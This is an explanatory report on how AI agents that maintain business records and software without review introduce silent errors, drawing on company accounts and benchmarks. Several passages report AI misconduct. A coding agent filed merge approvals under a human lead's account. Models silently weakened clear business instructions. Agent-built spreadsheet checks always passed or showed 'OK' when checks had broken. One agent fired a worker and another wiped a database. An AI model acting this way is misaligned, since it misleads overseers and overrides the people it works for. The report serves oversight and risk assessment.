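# Silent drift in business systems that AI agents build and maintain

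## Business systems that agents maintain without review

A business depends on records, such as contracts, customer lists, stock counts and ledgers, and on the software that reads and updates them. Until recently, people wrote that software and approved each change to it, even where machines made the daily entries. Since 2025, some organizations have handed much of this work to AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model that can read files, run commands, edit databases and work for hours without further instruction. A self-maintaining system is a set of records and software that AI agents create and keep changing, with no person reviewing individual changes.

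When agents maintain a business system without review, people still fix the mistakes that stop a program or set off an alert. Mistakes that leave everything running are more dangerous because they can go unnoticed. For example, if a wrong price goes onto an invoice and the customer pays it, next month's forecast starts from the wrong figure.

A firm can end up with a system like this without deciding to. Caimito Agile Life's *From AI Experiment to a Dependable Business Service* (2026) gives the illustrative case of an employee at a small wholesaler who uses an AI model to draft orders from customers' emails and checks the drafts. Her colleagues start using it too, and eventually the business relies on it to enter orders, although nobody decided that she would run a service.

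### The parts of a self-maintaining system

A hypothetical rental firm sends out 4,000 invoices a month at a list price of €250 each. For 320 of them, the customer's contract grants a 10% discount. Agents keep the firm's records and maintain two programs. The contract program draws up and displays the agreements, and the billing program calculates what each customer owes.

The firm's source records hold facts that came from outside the firm and that no program can recompute, such as who signed a contract, what it was for, and on what terms. If an agent overwrites one of these facts, the true value survives only in a backup or on the signed paper.

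The schema is the declared structure of the data, meaning its tables, fields, types and units. The rental firm's schema has a discount field in percent, so 10 means ten percent. Programs tend to depend on more than the database enforces. A database will reject the word "ten" in a numeric field, but the fact that the number is a percentage may appear only in a comment or in the code that reads the field.

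Code turns the records into results. The billing program takes the list price and deducts the discount, dividing the stored number by 100 because it expects a percentage:

€250 × (1 − 10/100) = €225

That €225 is derived data, meaning data computed from other records, such as an invoice total, a revenue report or a forecast. A firm can recompute derived data as long as it still has the inputs and the right code. It can also recompute the amount on an invoice it has already sent, but the customer has a copy and may have paid it.

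The rest of the system consists of the agents' own notes and instructions, which newcomers tend to overlook. A language model works only from its training and its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, so anything an agent should remember from an earlier job has to be in a file that it will read. In *Harness engineering*, an account of a product that OpenAI built entirely with agents, Lopopolo (2026) explains that his team therefore treats a folder of design documents, plans and decision logs as the "system of record", with a file of roughly 100 lines as a map to it. The team had first tried one big instruction file, but it filled up with stale rules, and the agents could not tell which rules still applied.

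When notes in such memory are missing or outdated, they can change what an agent does next, just as a wrong line of code can. This seems to have happened in two experiments with AI shop managers. At a Stockholm café that the startup Andon Labs put under an agent's management, the agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, along with canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an Andon Labs employee's guess that earlier orders had dropped out of the context window. In San Francisco, an agent called Luna fired a shop worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had lost track of the policy it had written.

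### Three systems of 2026, and how much human review remained

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI started with an empty repository (the versioned store of a project's files) in late August 2025 and a rule that no person would write any code. Five months later, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had produced about a million lines. The team, which began with three engineers and later grew to seven, had guided roughly 1,500 pull requests to merging. A pull request is a proposed change to the files, and at most companies a colleague reads it before merging it. The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users. Codex wrote the application, tests, documentation, review comments and definitions of the dashboards that show whether the product is healthy.

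People on that team may read a pull request but need not. Codex reviews its own change, requests reviews from other agents, answers their comments and often merges the result itself. In an interview, Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that most human review now happens after the merge. He likened his position to that of a technical lead over 500 people, who reads a sample of the code to learn where teams are struggling. Two human steps stayed compulsory. A person cuts the release, and a person approves a smoke test, which is a short trial of whether the main functions work. A smoke test will catch an application that fails to open. It is much less likely to catch one that opens normally and shows a slightly wrong number. (StrongDM, a company that sells access-control software, has gone further and made it a rule that people must not review code.)

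Lopopolo argues for such light control on the grounds that at this volume "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That seems right for an internal application, where the next version replaces the last. The argument applies poorly to invoicing, because a new version of the software doesn't correct an invoice that a customer has already paid. Lopopolo also warns against assuming that the approach works elsewhere without similar investment, and says that nobody yet knows how well a system written entirely by agents stays coherent over years.

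ABC Legal, a US company of 1,100 employees that delivers legal documents, had more than fifty agents in production by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *How ABC Legal turned every employee into a builder* (2026). The company's chief technology officer, Brandon Fuller, had the 15 members of a steering committee, none of them software developers, copy a template and describe to Anthropic's coding agent what they wanted. All 15 had a working agent within a week, and then they trained their colleagues.

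ABC Legal stores each agent as text in a repository: its prompt, tool list, schedule, credentials and memory. Any change to these requires a pull request that someone approves. The approver need not be an engineer, since the new builders send their pull requests to each other. People don't review all of the agents' work, though. One agent compares each incoming job with the court's website and adjusts the job record to match. Another sends records of completed deliveries to a customer every day. Most of the agents have a single task and are ones "whose output no one grades". Most of the others start by recommending actions for a person to accept or reject. Once an agent does its task at least as well as the staff, it acts alone, and the company continues to measure its performance.

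Anthropic's account gives only one measure of quality, for an agent that checks completed service jobs and agrees with the compliance team about 98% of the time. They disagree on about one job in fifty, and Anthropic does not report who was right in those cases. Vonk (2026), in *The hurdle was git, not the AI*, points out that the vendor of the product published all these numbers, and that its account contains no incident, rollback or rejected pull request. The lack of reported problems is weak evidence of safety, because if nobody grades the output, the report would look much the same whether or not the agents made errors.

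In February, the bookkeeping company Pilot (2026) announced an "AI Accountant" that sets up a client's books, closes past periods and produces the financial statements with "zero human intervention". The system logs every transaction and decision, and the business owner can look through the log and adjust entries. The claim comes from a product launch, and Pilot gave no error rate. Four months later, the company released a version for accounting firms that lets them review and approve the work or step in, according to Accounting Today's *Pilot touts Meridian, says AI comparable to seasoned accountant*.

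None of these three fully fits the definition of a self-maintaining system. OpenAI's agents change the software freely, but a person approves each release. ABC Legal's agents write to business records and no one grades most of the results, but a person approves each change to the agents. Pilot's announcement covers the books but not who maintains the software behind them. To build a system that fits the definition, an organization would only need to combine OpenAI's way of changing code with ABC Legal's way of handling records, and both already work well enough that the companies advertise them.

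Such organizations are still a minority, at least in software. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by an AI code review vendor, in which 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 47% said their organizations rely on agents to review code that those same agents wrote. Review records can also be misleading. *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (Pipeline Mag, 2026) describes an audit by Adam Manji, technical lead at the startup Bashi AI, of the merges there that required a second person's approval. In 71 of the 263 merges, the only approvals were ones that a coding agent had filed under Manji's account.

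Larger companies drop human review selectively. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a Meta system that scores code changes for risk, has a language model review the safer ones and merges those that pass. It had merged more than 331,000 changes by the time of the paper. RADAR excludes human-written changes to code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on corporate financial reporting. That exclusion is relevant to operators whose agents maintain billing programs. In November the open-source project PyTorch adopted a similar tool for its own maintainers' changes, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

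Changes that went through RADAR caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Part of this gap must exist because RADAR handles the changes least likely to cause trouble. The figure also leaves out any incident that nobody has noticed.

### Silent errors and silent drift

One day an agent tidying the rental firm's database changes the discount field from a percentage to a fraction, so that 10 becomes 0.10. This is a reasonable thing to do, and plenty of databases store rates that way. The agent converts the existing values and updates the contract program, which goes on displaying a 10% discount. It does not update the billing program, which still divides the stored number by 100 and now deducts 0.10% instead of 10%:

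€250 × (1 − 0.10/100) = €249.75

The affected customers should pay €225, but they receive invoices for €249.75. No program stops, because 0.10 is a valid number and €249.75 is a plausible price. The wrong amount then enters everything the firm computes from its invoices.

A silent error is a wrong value, deletion or behavior that triggers no failure message or alert. Silent drift is the growing gap between what a system records and what is true as these errors accumulate. If agents misrecord a few returned machines each week, by the end of the year the stock list no longer matches the machines in the yard, even though no single error did much harm.

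The discount error came from schema drift, a change in the structure or meaning of data that the programs using it have not taken into account. Structural changes are often easier to notice. If the agent had renamed the field, the billing program would probably have failed on its next run. Instead, the field kept its name and still held a number, and only the meaning of that number changed. The same thing happens when a supplier starts entering kilograms in a weight column that used to hold pounds.

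Two kinds of record help an investigator trace a wrong figure to its cause. Data lineage records which inputs and which code produced each value. A clerk puzzled by an invoice for €249.75 could use it to find the list price, the stored 0.10 and the version of the billing program that combined them. An audit trail records every change, including what changed, when, by whom and on what basis, and its entries can't be altered. Once lineage had led the clerk to the suspicious 0.10, the rental firm's audit trail would show which agent had replaced a 10 with it in the discount field, on what date and as part of which tidying task.

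Both records help only once someone has a reason to look at them. An invariant, which is a condition that every correct state of the system must meet and that a program can test, can provide that reason. For example, a program can check that every invoice equals the list price less the discount in the signed contract.

Silent drift differs from more familiar failures, and the usual defenses against those do little about it. A crash is obvious when it happens. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports a case in which an agent wiped the database in nine seconds. This does far more damage than a wrong discount, but programs that find an empty database stop working, and people start looking for the backup the same day.

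A break-in involves someone acting without permission, so defenders can watch for strange logins and for accounts that access data they shouldn't. The rental firm's agent had a genuine login, a legitimate task and permission to edit the discount field, so a security monitor would not have flagged the edit.

Engineers also use the word "drift" for a change in a model's own quality or habits, for instance after its maker releases a new version. Lopopolo's team saw a mild case with version 5.3 of the model and a new ability to run commands in the background. Codex became less likely to wait for slow scripts, and the team had to rework its build process to finish in under a minute. An operator can check for such changes by regularly giving the model the same test tasks. Silent drift, by contrast, is in the records and the code, and it can grow while the model performs as well as it did on the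 first day. Switching to a better model doesn't repair it by itself. The field still holds 0.10 and the billing program still divides it by 100 until something prompts an agent or a person to compare the two programs.

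## How often agents damage the records and software they maintain

Companies that run agents without review publish few error rates, so most evidence on how often agents introduce silent errors comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks whose correct results researchers know or can compute. Several benchmarks test parts of the work of maintaining a business's systems, such as editing a document many times, changing one figure in a set of linked files or extending a program the agent wrote earlier. None reproduces a business that agents have maintained for a year.

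### Twenty edits to one document

In April 2026, Microsoft researchers released DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures what happens to a document when someone repeatedly hands it to a language model without checking the results. Grading such work is normally expensive because an expert has to write out the correct result of every edit. The researchers avoided this expense by using only edits that can be exactly reversed.

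At the rental firm, for example, an agent might be told to split the price list into one file for each type of machine. In a second session, with no memory of the first, the agent is given those files and told to merge them into a single list in the original order. If it does both jobs properly, the merged list has the same content as the original, so any difference can be counted as damage without anyone having to write an answer key.

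Because each round trip should end where it began, the researchers could chain as many as they liked. Call the original document s₀, the model M, the i-th edit aᵢ and its reverse bᵢ. Each round trip applies the edit and then the reverse to whatever the last round trip left behind:

sᵢ = M(M(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ), bᵢ)

After k edits, which make k/2 round trips, the reconstruction score is the similarity between the original and what remains:

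score(k) = sim(s₀, sₖ⸝₂)

The researchers report similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, as a percentage. They wrote a separate program to compute it for each of 52 fields, so a recipe, for instance, loses points for a wrong ingredient but not for a change in layout. They also asked a language model to rate how similar two documents were. When the documents were of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores. Such ratings tended to be high for documents that looked much like the original but contained serious errors. An operator who has one agent skim another's edits will probably have the same problem.

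The benchmark has 310 work environments, each with a document and several reversible edits. The documents are 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the model also receives other, unneeded files. The researchers tested 19 models on ten round trips, each consisting of an edit and its reversal, for a total of 20 edits. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 80.9%. The three strongest models lost about a quarter of the content on average.

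OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip, 71.5% after ten, and 58.7% when the researchers extended the chain to 50, so a short trial would have greatly understated the damage. The losses slowed but didn't stop, even though the later edits repeated earlier ones. The startup Penrose had already seen a similar pattern in bookkeeping. In its AccountingBench test (2025), models closed a real company's books month after month, and their results began close to an accountant's but drifted away as early errors carried forward.

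### Most of the damage comes from a few large failures

The average loss of a quarter comes mostly from large losses in single round trips, not from small losses that accumulate with each edit. Round trips in which the document lost at least ten points, which the researchers called critical failures, account for about 80% of all the damage. In most other round trips, the document came back nearly intact.

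Over 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one critical failure in 38% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 50% and GPT 5.4 in 55%. Stronger models had large failures later and less often, but they did not make noticeably fewer small errors.

A model is hard to judge from a small trial because the trial may miss its critical failures. GPT 5.4 had a critical failure in about 14% of first round trips, so someone who tried it on five documents, one round trip each, would have a 47% chance (0.86⁵) of seeing none. However, a failure that ruins a tenth of a document at once should be easier for a program to detect than the same amount of damage spread over many edits, if the program is designed to check for the right thing.

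Counting records often fails to reveal damage. To classify the damage, the researchers counted the elements in each document before and after a round trip. They attributed any fall in the count to deletion and the rest of the loss to corruption, meaning content that is still there but wrong. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly corrupted it. Comparing row counts before and after an edit would therefore have caught much of the damage from older models but will miss much of the damage from better ones. It would also have missed the rental firm's error, because all 320 discounts were still in the database after the agent changed them.

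### What made the damage better or worse

Python code was the main exception. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification published after public discussion of the results, reports an average loss of under 1% in Python workflows. Models also did comparatively well on database schemas and other material with a strict, repetitive structure, but worse on recipes, fiction and other text with a varied vocabulary. Splitting, merging and classifying, which require the model to rearrange a whole document, caused more damage than local changes to a few words. For the rental firm, this suggests more caution about an agent that reorganizes the contract archive than about one that corrects a customer's phone number.

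Longer documents were damaged more, and the gap widened with every edit. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000. Without unneeded files in the context, its final score rose from 71.5% to 77.8%.

The researchers let four OpenAI models read and write files and run Python, and all four ended with lower scores than when they returned the edited text directly. GPT 5.4 finished at 68.3%. A short script can change one column and leave the others alone, but in about half of its runs GPT 5.4 wrote the files out itself instead of using code to change them. Limiting agents to narrow database commands would prevent some of this damage, although a badly written command can still change thousands of rows at once.

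Microsoft warns against reading the results as a measure of how well AI systems do real work. The benchmark is a stress test with "limited human verification between steps" and a simple set of tools, whereas production systems can add verification loops and software built for their field. The score also doesn't measure whether the user would have been satisfied with the edited document. These points are fair, but Microsoft's note gives no figures for how much the additional safeguards reduce the damage, and a self-maintaining system also runs with little human checking between steps.

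The models are also out of date. OpenAI has released several generations since GPT 5.4 came out in March 2026. Scores in GPT 5.4's model family had risen from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months, so today's models would probably do better on the same test.

DELEGATE-52 would miss an important kind of error even if agents scored higher on it. The rental firm's discount change would have scored 100%, because multiplying by 100 restores every original value. The error was failing to update the billing program.

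### Edits that have to reach other files

OfficeEditBench, released in September 2026, covers that second kind of error. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) explains that an agent making a small edit to an office file must carry the change through to everything that depends on it and leave everything else alone. In one task, a workbook gives California's electricity total for January as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours, but the approved records imply 20,075,477. The agent must correct the workbook, the chart in a presentation and the conclusions that rest on the figure, without changing the raw source records, the other months or the other states.

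The benchmark has 170 such tasks with spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. Wu and Wu compared OpenAI's Codex and two office assistants, WorkBuddy and Doubao. An output passes only if it meets every requirement of the task.

| Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: a local edit to one file | 43 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Medium: business edits, some across linked files | 37 of 70 | 35 of 70 | 44 of 70 |
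| Hard: three linked files and several sources of evidence | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

On the hard tasks, WorkBuddy delivered files that opened normally 46 times out of 50, Codex 49 times and Doubao all 50 times. A user who checked the work only by opening the files would therefore have noticed a problem in 5 of the 150 cases, but all 150 failed the automatic checks.

Some rejected work from WorkBuddy's medium tasks shows how an edit can look right at first and cause errors later. In one workbook, the displayed values were correct, but the agent had reportedly replaced a formula for an average with a fixed number, which won't update when next month's data arrive. In another task, the agent redefined a late flight as one delayed by 15 minutes or more, but the summary still listed a flight that was exactly 15 minutes late as on time. In a third, the agent changed a payment deadline to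 30 days after acceptance and dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a compliant invoice.

Agents sometimes made every required change but also altered something else. Among the medium tasks, 49 of Codex's outputs contained all the required updates, but 5 of these (10%) failed because of changes to protected content. For WorkBuddy, it was 8 of 45 (18%). These may be the study's most useful figures for someone who runs a self-maintaining system, because tests that check only for the required updates would not detect these failures.

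Some side effects are minor. Codex failed eight easy tasks because a hidden worksheet had become visible, which poses little business risk. Wu and Wu also caution that the automatic checks may reject acceptable alternatives, that no independent reviewers checked the outputs, and that the products did not all work under the same conditions. The 50 hard tasks are variations on four scenarios, so a single unusual feature can affect many of them. The zeros show that current products seldom complete a complicated, linked edit perfectly, but the results may still have been useful, since Codex met about half of the weighted requirements on those tasks.

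### The strongest agents misread more than they miscalculate

Another benchmark, MBABench-2.0, indicates why capable agents get business figures wrong. A team mostly from Columbia Business School published it in October 2026. It requires agents to build financial models in spreadsheets from only instructions and input data. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) gave 101 tasks to 20 agents, each a combination of an AI model and the software around it. The hardest task would take an experienced modeler an estimated 33 hours.

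The top agent, Codex running GPT-6 Astra, passed 16% of the tasks. That figure understates how often the numbers were right, because a pass also requires the workbook to meet nearly all of 128 other criteria, such as clear labels and no hard-coded numbers in formulas. On numbers alone, the best agent answered every question correctly in 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above and 45% of the hard ones.

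Poeltl and colleagues then examined every attempt with a wrong number. For the 12 agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, 85% of the wrong attempts came from misreading the instructions or from poor professional judgment, and 13% came from mistakes in building or delivering the workbook. For the eight agents built on other models, misreading or poor judgment accounted for 52% and workbook mistakes for 47%. Better models have largely stopped producing broken formulas, but Poeltl and colleagues found that these models misread instructions and misjudge accounting questions as often as weaker ones.

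One agent misread an instruction to pay salaries every two weeks and paid the full monthly salary twice a month. In another task, seven agents reported a capital account's balance, 933.6 million, instead of its change over the period, 26.4 million. Other errors came from poor judgment, such as comparing a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it.

A broken formula often shows an error code in its cell. But when an agent misreads an instruction, it produces a workbook in which all the formulas work and all the totals agree, even though the answer is wrong. Recalculating gives the same wrong answer, and so does a second agent that misreads the instruction in the same way. To find the error, someone has to check the workbook against the instruction, the contract or the bank statement.

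The checks that agents built into their workbooks did little to catch these problems. On one task, Codex set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then tested whether it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is always true of an average. In dozens of workbooks from several agents, an overall status cell could show "OK" even when some of the checks feeding it had broken. In one of these, the status formula counted cells containing "FAIL", so it missed checks that had crashed and contained an error code instead.

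MBABench-2.0 tests whether agents can build spreadsheets, not whether they can keep them up to date, but some of the faults it found would cause problems at the first update. When asked to build a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's accounts day by day for ten years, 11 of 14 agents produced one that worked only for the dates in the instructions. Starting the forecast later or extending it would require editing the workbook by hand. These 11 included the only agent that answered all 130 questions on the task correctly.

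Models can also depart from an instruction they haven't misunderstood. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or changed the instruction without flagging it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 43% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%, compared with 6% for the other 13 models combined. In legal work, the two Claude models reached 71%. When AlShikh challenged 65 of these changes, the model's reply acknowledged in three out of four cases that it had substituted its own judgment.

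These were drafting tasks, and a model that softens a harsh clause may still copy an invoice number accurately. The result still matters for record keeping, because if one agent writes a contract and another takes the billing terms from it, a silently softened clause becomes the firm's official record of what the customer agreed to. The two models are among the most capable on the market, so an operator can't assume that a stronger model makes fewer silent changes of every type.

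### Software that agents extend again and again

Python's loss rate in DELEGATE-52 was low, but the benchmark measured only whether a program's content survived a round trip. Maintaining software also means adding code that fits what is already there, so the low loss rate does not show that the software half of a self-maintaining system is safe.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. Each problem has three to eight checkpoints. An agent writes a program for the first, then extends its own code to meet a new requirement at each later one, without any record of its earlier reasoning. In one problem, a tool that searches Python files must later handle other programming languages, then more complex patterns, then automatic corrections. An agent that wrote the first version for Python alone has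 to work within that design or rebuild. The agents get written specifications with examples but never see the tests.

A checkpoint can count as solved under three grades. The strict grade requires the program to pass all the tests for the current requirement and all earlier ones. The isolation grade requires it to pass only the tests for the current requirement. The core grade is the most lenient and covers only behavior that the specification states or shows explicitly.

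Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code itself changed. Their erosion score captures a common habit of coding agents, which is to squeeze each new case into a function that is already long instead of writing a separate one. It builds on cyclomatic complexity, a standard count of the independent paths through a piece of code, which rises by one with every additional decision such as an "if". Each function f gets a mass:

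mass(f) = complexity(f) × √(lines of code in f)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose the rental firm's billing program has one large function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and eight small ones with a complexity of 2 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160. Each small one has a mass of 2 × √25 = 10, for a total of 80. Erosion is 160/240, or 0.67.

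That is close to the average erosion for the agents' code, 0.68. Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects and found an average of 0.34, with little difference between hobby projects and major ones. Erosion rose over the course of 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the projects' histories. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, averaged 0.44 for agents and 0.19 for the open-source projects.

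It also rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' code. This comparison is rough, because each agent step was a whole new requirement, while each step in a human project was one recorded change, which may be only a few lines. The difference in level is harder to dismiss, although mature projects have had years of cleanup and the agents' code had none.

Telling the agents to write cleaner code improved their initial code, but across models the code still deteriorated at about the same pace. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, average erosion for GPT 5.5 fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict solve rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

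Newer models have improved the picture only slightly. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page, as it stood in late November 2026, gives these results for some of the leading configurations:

| Model and reasoning effort | Strict | In isolation | Core | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 |
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 25.5% | 67.9% | 0.79 |
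| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 |

GPT 6 Astra has the highest strict score, only 1.5 points above GPT 5.5. Setting Opus 5.5 to think longer made its code much less eroded but no more correct. The list did not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

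The gap between the first two columns bears most directly on silent drift. GPT 6 Astra's program passed every test for the newest requirement at 62 of the 196 checkpoints. At 30 of those 62, it failed at least one test for an earlier requirement, either because the agent had broken a feature that used to work or because the feature had never been right. An operator who tested only the latest change would have approved all 62. The core column shows that the behavior spelled out in the specification worked about twice as often as the full set of cases, so the same programs would look better in a demonstration than in full testing.

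The absolute scores understate how well agents do in daily practice, because Orlanski and colleagues removed problems that the best agents could solve in one go, and a single missed edge case fails a checkpoint. Outside the benchmark, agents can also usually run the existing tests before they submit a change. Eroded code can still be correct, but it may make the next change harder to get right. If the discount calculation appears in four places in the billing program, an agent that changes the meaning of the discount field has to find all four. Orlanski and colleagues cite earlier research that links such code to slower and costlier maintenance, but their experiment doesn't isolate how many errors the erosion causes, because the later checkpoints also demand more of the program.

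### From benchmark scores to a live system

None of these percentages measures the share of changes that go wrong in a running business. A reconstruction score of 81% measures how much of a document survived 20 edits. A pass rate of 16% counts tasks with no serious fault of any kind, and many of the faults would be obvious to anyone who opened the file. Snorkel AI also lists a benchmark for revenue operations, which includes updating business records, and the best agent completes 18% of its tasks. An operator needs to know how many failures would have passed unnoticed, but the listing doesn't separate these from failures that would have stopped the work.

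The number of silent errors that get into a system each month depends on three quantities:

silent errors = n × p × (1 − d)

Here n is the number of changes, p is the chance that a change contains an error that doesn't stop the system, and d is the share of those errors that the checks catch before the change takes effect. If the rental firm's agents make 2,000 changes a month, one in a hundred contains such an error, and the checks catch nine out of ten, then two silent errors get through each month. One might be a misspelled street name and the other the discount change, which affects 320 invoices every month until someone finds it.

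The benchmarks are most informative about p. Their results are good evidence that p is well above zero for any current agent, but they don't establish its value for a particular firm. That value may be lower than the test results suggest, because researchers deliberately choose difficult tasks (a benchmark that every model passes is of little use), and much of a firm's daily work is closer to OfficeEditBench's easy edits or even simpler. It may also be higher, because DELEGATE-52 used short documents, precise instructions and only 20 edits in its main test, and damage increased with document length, the number of edits and the amount of irrelevant material. Business archives contain many long documents that are edited often, along with a lot of irrelevant material, and staff often give vague instructions.

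These comparisons also lack a human baseline. Nobody has tested a team of clerks on DELEGATE-52's 20 edits, and Poeltl and colleagues report no human pass rate for the spreadsheets. People also transpose digits and forget to update the second file, so the results don't show whether a firm that replaces its clerks with agents ends up with more errors or fewer. They do show that agents make errors often enough to need checks that don't depend on someone happening to notice.

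For d, the benchmarks offer hints about what kind of check to use, but no number. A comparison of record counts catches deletions, which the best models now seldom make. Rerunning the tests for earlier requirements would expose many of the cases in which new code sits on top of a broken feature. Misreadings are the hardest, because p and d are then no longer independent. If an agent takes "every two weeks" to mean twice a month and also writes the test for the payroll program, the test will expect the same wrong amount. A firm could have hundreds of passing checks and a very low d for the errors that its agents are most likely to make. (How well agents find faults in their own work is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

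An operator can use both methods to estimate p for a particular system. Reversible edits on a copy of the firm's own records need no answer key, and they show how much content the agents lose on documents of the size and type the firm uses. They won't reveal an error like the changed discount field. To find errors of that kind, someone has to take a few dozen past changes, list everything each should have altered and everything it should have left alone, and have the agents make those changes again.

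## How one error spreads and stays unnoticed

A business system can be drawn as a graph in which each value is a point, with arrows to every value that a program or agent computes or copies from it. At the rental firm, arrows run from the discount field to 320 invoices a month, from each invoice to the ledger, and from the ledger to the tax return and the forecast.

An error can reach anything downstream of it. It spreads widely if many parts of the system use the wrong value directly, which engineers call high fan-out. It becomes hard to remove if agents have copied the value into several places, because correcting one copy leaves the others wrong. An error can also circulate in a loop, in which an agent reads a conclusion from an earlier session, treats it as fact and writes it down again.

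### The discount error, from invoice to forecast

After the agent changes the discount field, each of the 320 customers pays €24.75 too much a month, €7,920 in total. The error spreads through the firm's figures as follows.

| Figure | Correct | With the error | Why nothing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discounted invoice | €225 | €249.75 | It is a plausible price |
| Monthly revenue in the ledger | €992,000 | €999,920 | Both sides of every entry match |
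| Monthly sales on the tax return | €992,000 | €999,920 | The return agrees with the ledger |
| Forecast for the next year, at constant sales | €11,904,000 | €11,999,040 | It follows from the recorded revenue |

The ledger balances because double-entry bookkeeping records each sale twice, once as revenue and once as money the customer owes. Both entries come from the same invoice, so both are too high by the same amount. Checking the bank statement doesn't help much either, because if the customer pays €249.75, the payment matches the invoice.

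A careful customer might pay only €225, and the €24.75 shortfall would be the first sign from outside the firm that something was wrong. But an agent that handles overdue accounts could easily treat the shortfall as an unpaid debt and send a reminder.

Revenue is 0.8% too high, which is easy to mistake for a good month. The firm pays tax on money it will have to give back, and it may buy machines based on the forecast. An agent preparing the monthly report might save a note that revenue per invoice has risen since the spring. After six months, the firm owes its customers €47,520.

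Firms made this kind of mistake long before AI agents. *General insurers to repay consumers $815 million for broken pricing promises*, published in 2023 by Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, reports that insurers overcharged more than 5.6 million consumers by an average of about A$145 each. ASIC told the insurers to simplify their pricing and fix their systems and controls. From March 2014 to September 2019, one of them, Insurance Australia Limited, failed to give customers the full loyalty and no-claims discounts it had promised. Bright Law's *ASIC Report on insurance pricing promises* notes that this affected over 600,000 customers and that a court fined the company A$40 million.

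### Estimating how far errors spread

A simple estimate of the damage multiplies three quantities:

wrong items = errors per day × items each error reaches × days until detection

The rate of new silent errors multiplied by the time each goes unnoticed gives the number of undetected errors in the system at any one time. Suppose two silent errors a month, or one every 15 days, get past the rental firm's checks. If each reaches 50 records, invoices or reports and goes unnoticed for 90 days, the firm has 1/15 × 50 × 90 = 300 wrong items at any time. Items stay wrong after detection until someone corrects them.

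The estimate assumes that an error does all its damage at once. That is roughly true of a wrong address, but a fault in the billing program produces new wrong invoices every month. For faults like this, the detection delay counts twice, because a longer delay means both more undetected faults and more wrong items from each. If faults appear at a steady rate e, each produces q wrong items a day, and each goes unnoticed for D days, then there are e × D undetected faults with an average age of D/2:

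wrong items = (e × D) × (q × D/2) = e × q × D²/2

If a fault like the discount error occurred once a year, with a delay of six months, the firm would have an average of 1/12 × 320 × 6²/2 = 480 wrong invoices outstanding. Halving the delay to three months would cut that average by three quarters, to 120, whereas halving the number of faults would cut it only by half.

Correcting an error quickly can limit the damage even when it reaches many systems. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* describes a fault in software that routes requests to AI models and records their cost. Every installation fetches the same price file when it starts. When an invalid version of that file was published, older installations switched to a built-in copy without warning. That copy lacked newer models, so the software recorded their cost as zero while requests to them went through normally. The maintainers reversed the change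 after about 20 minutes.

The average number of items an error affects can be misleading, because most errors affect a handful and a few affect thousands. An operator will learn more from a separate estimate for each widely used field than from one estimate for the whole system. The discount, tax rate and currency fields would be sensible places to start.

### Copies that a correction doesn't reach

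When a firm learns that a fact has changed, an agent has to update every place that holds it. The digital agency Mostly Serious tested this in a simulated company with support tickets, billing records, work orders and internal messages. An agent running GPT-5.4 received early information, then more accurate information. Its paper, *When AI Fixes the Summary but Leaves the System Wrong*, reports that at least one business record was still wrong at the end of 32 of the 36 runs. The agent often wrote a better summary but left the billing or account-review fields out of date.

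Telling the agent to check which fields needed changing helped only a little. All nine runs without this instruction failed, as did seven of the nine with it. The agency sells services that address this problem, it tested only two business scenarios, and it counted a single wrong field as a failure. Even so, the result fits the benchmark evidence that agents often miss some of the places they need to update. It also shows why reading an agent's summary is a poor way to check its work, since the summary may be the only place where the new information is correct.

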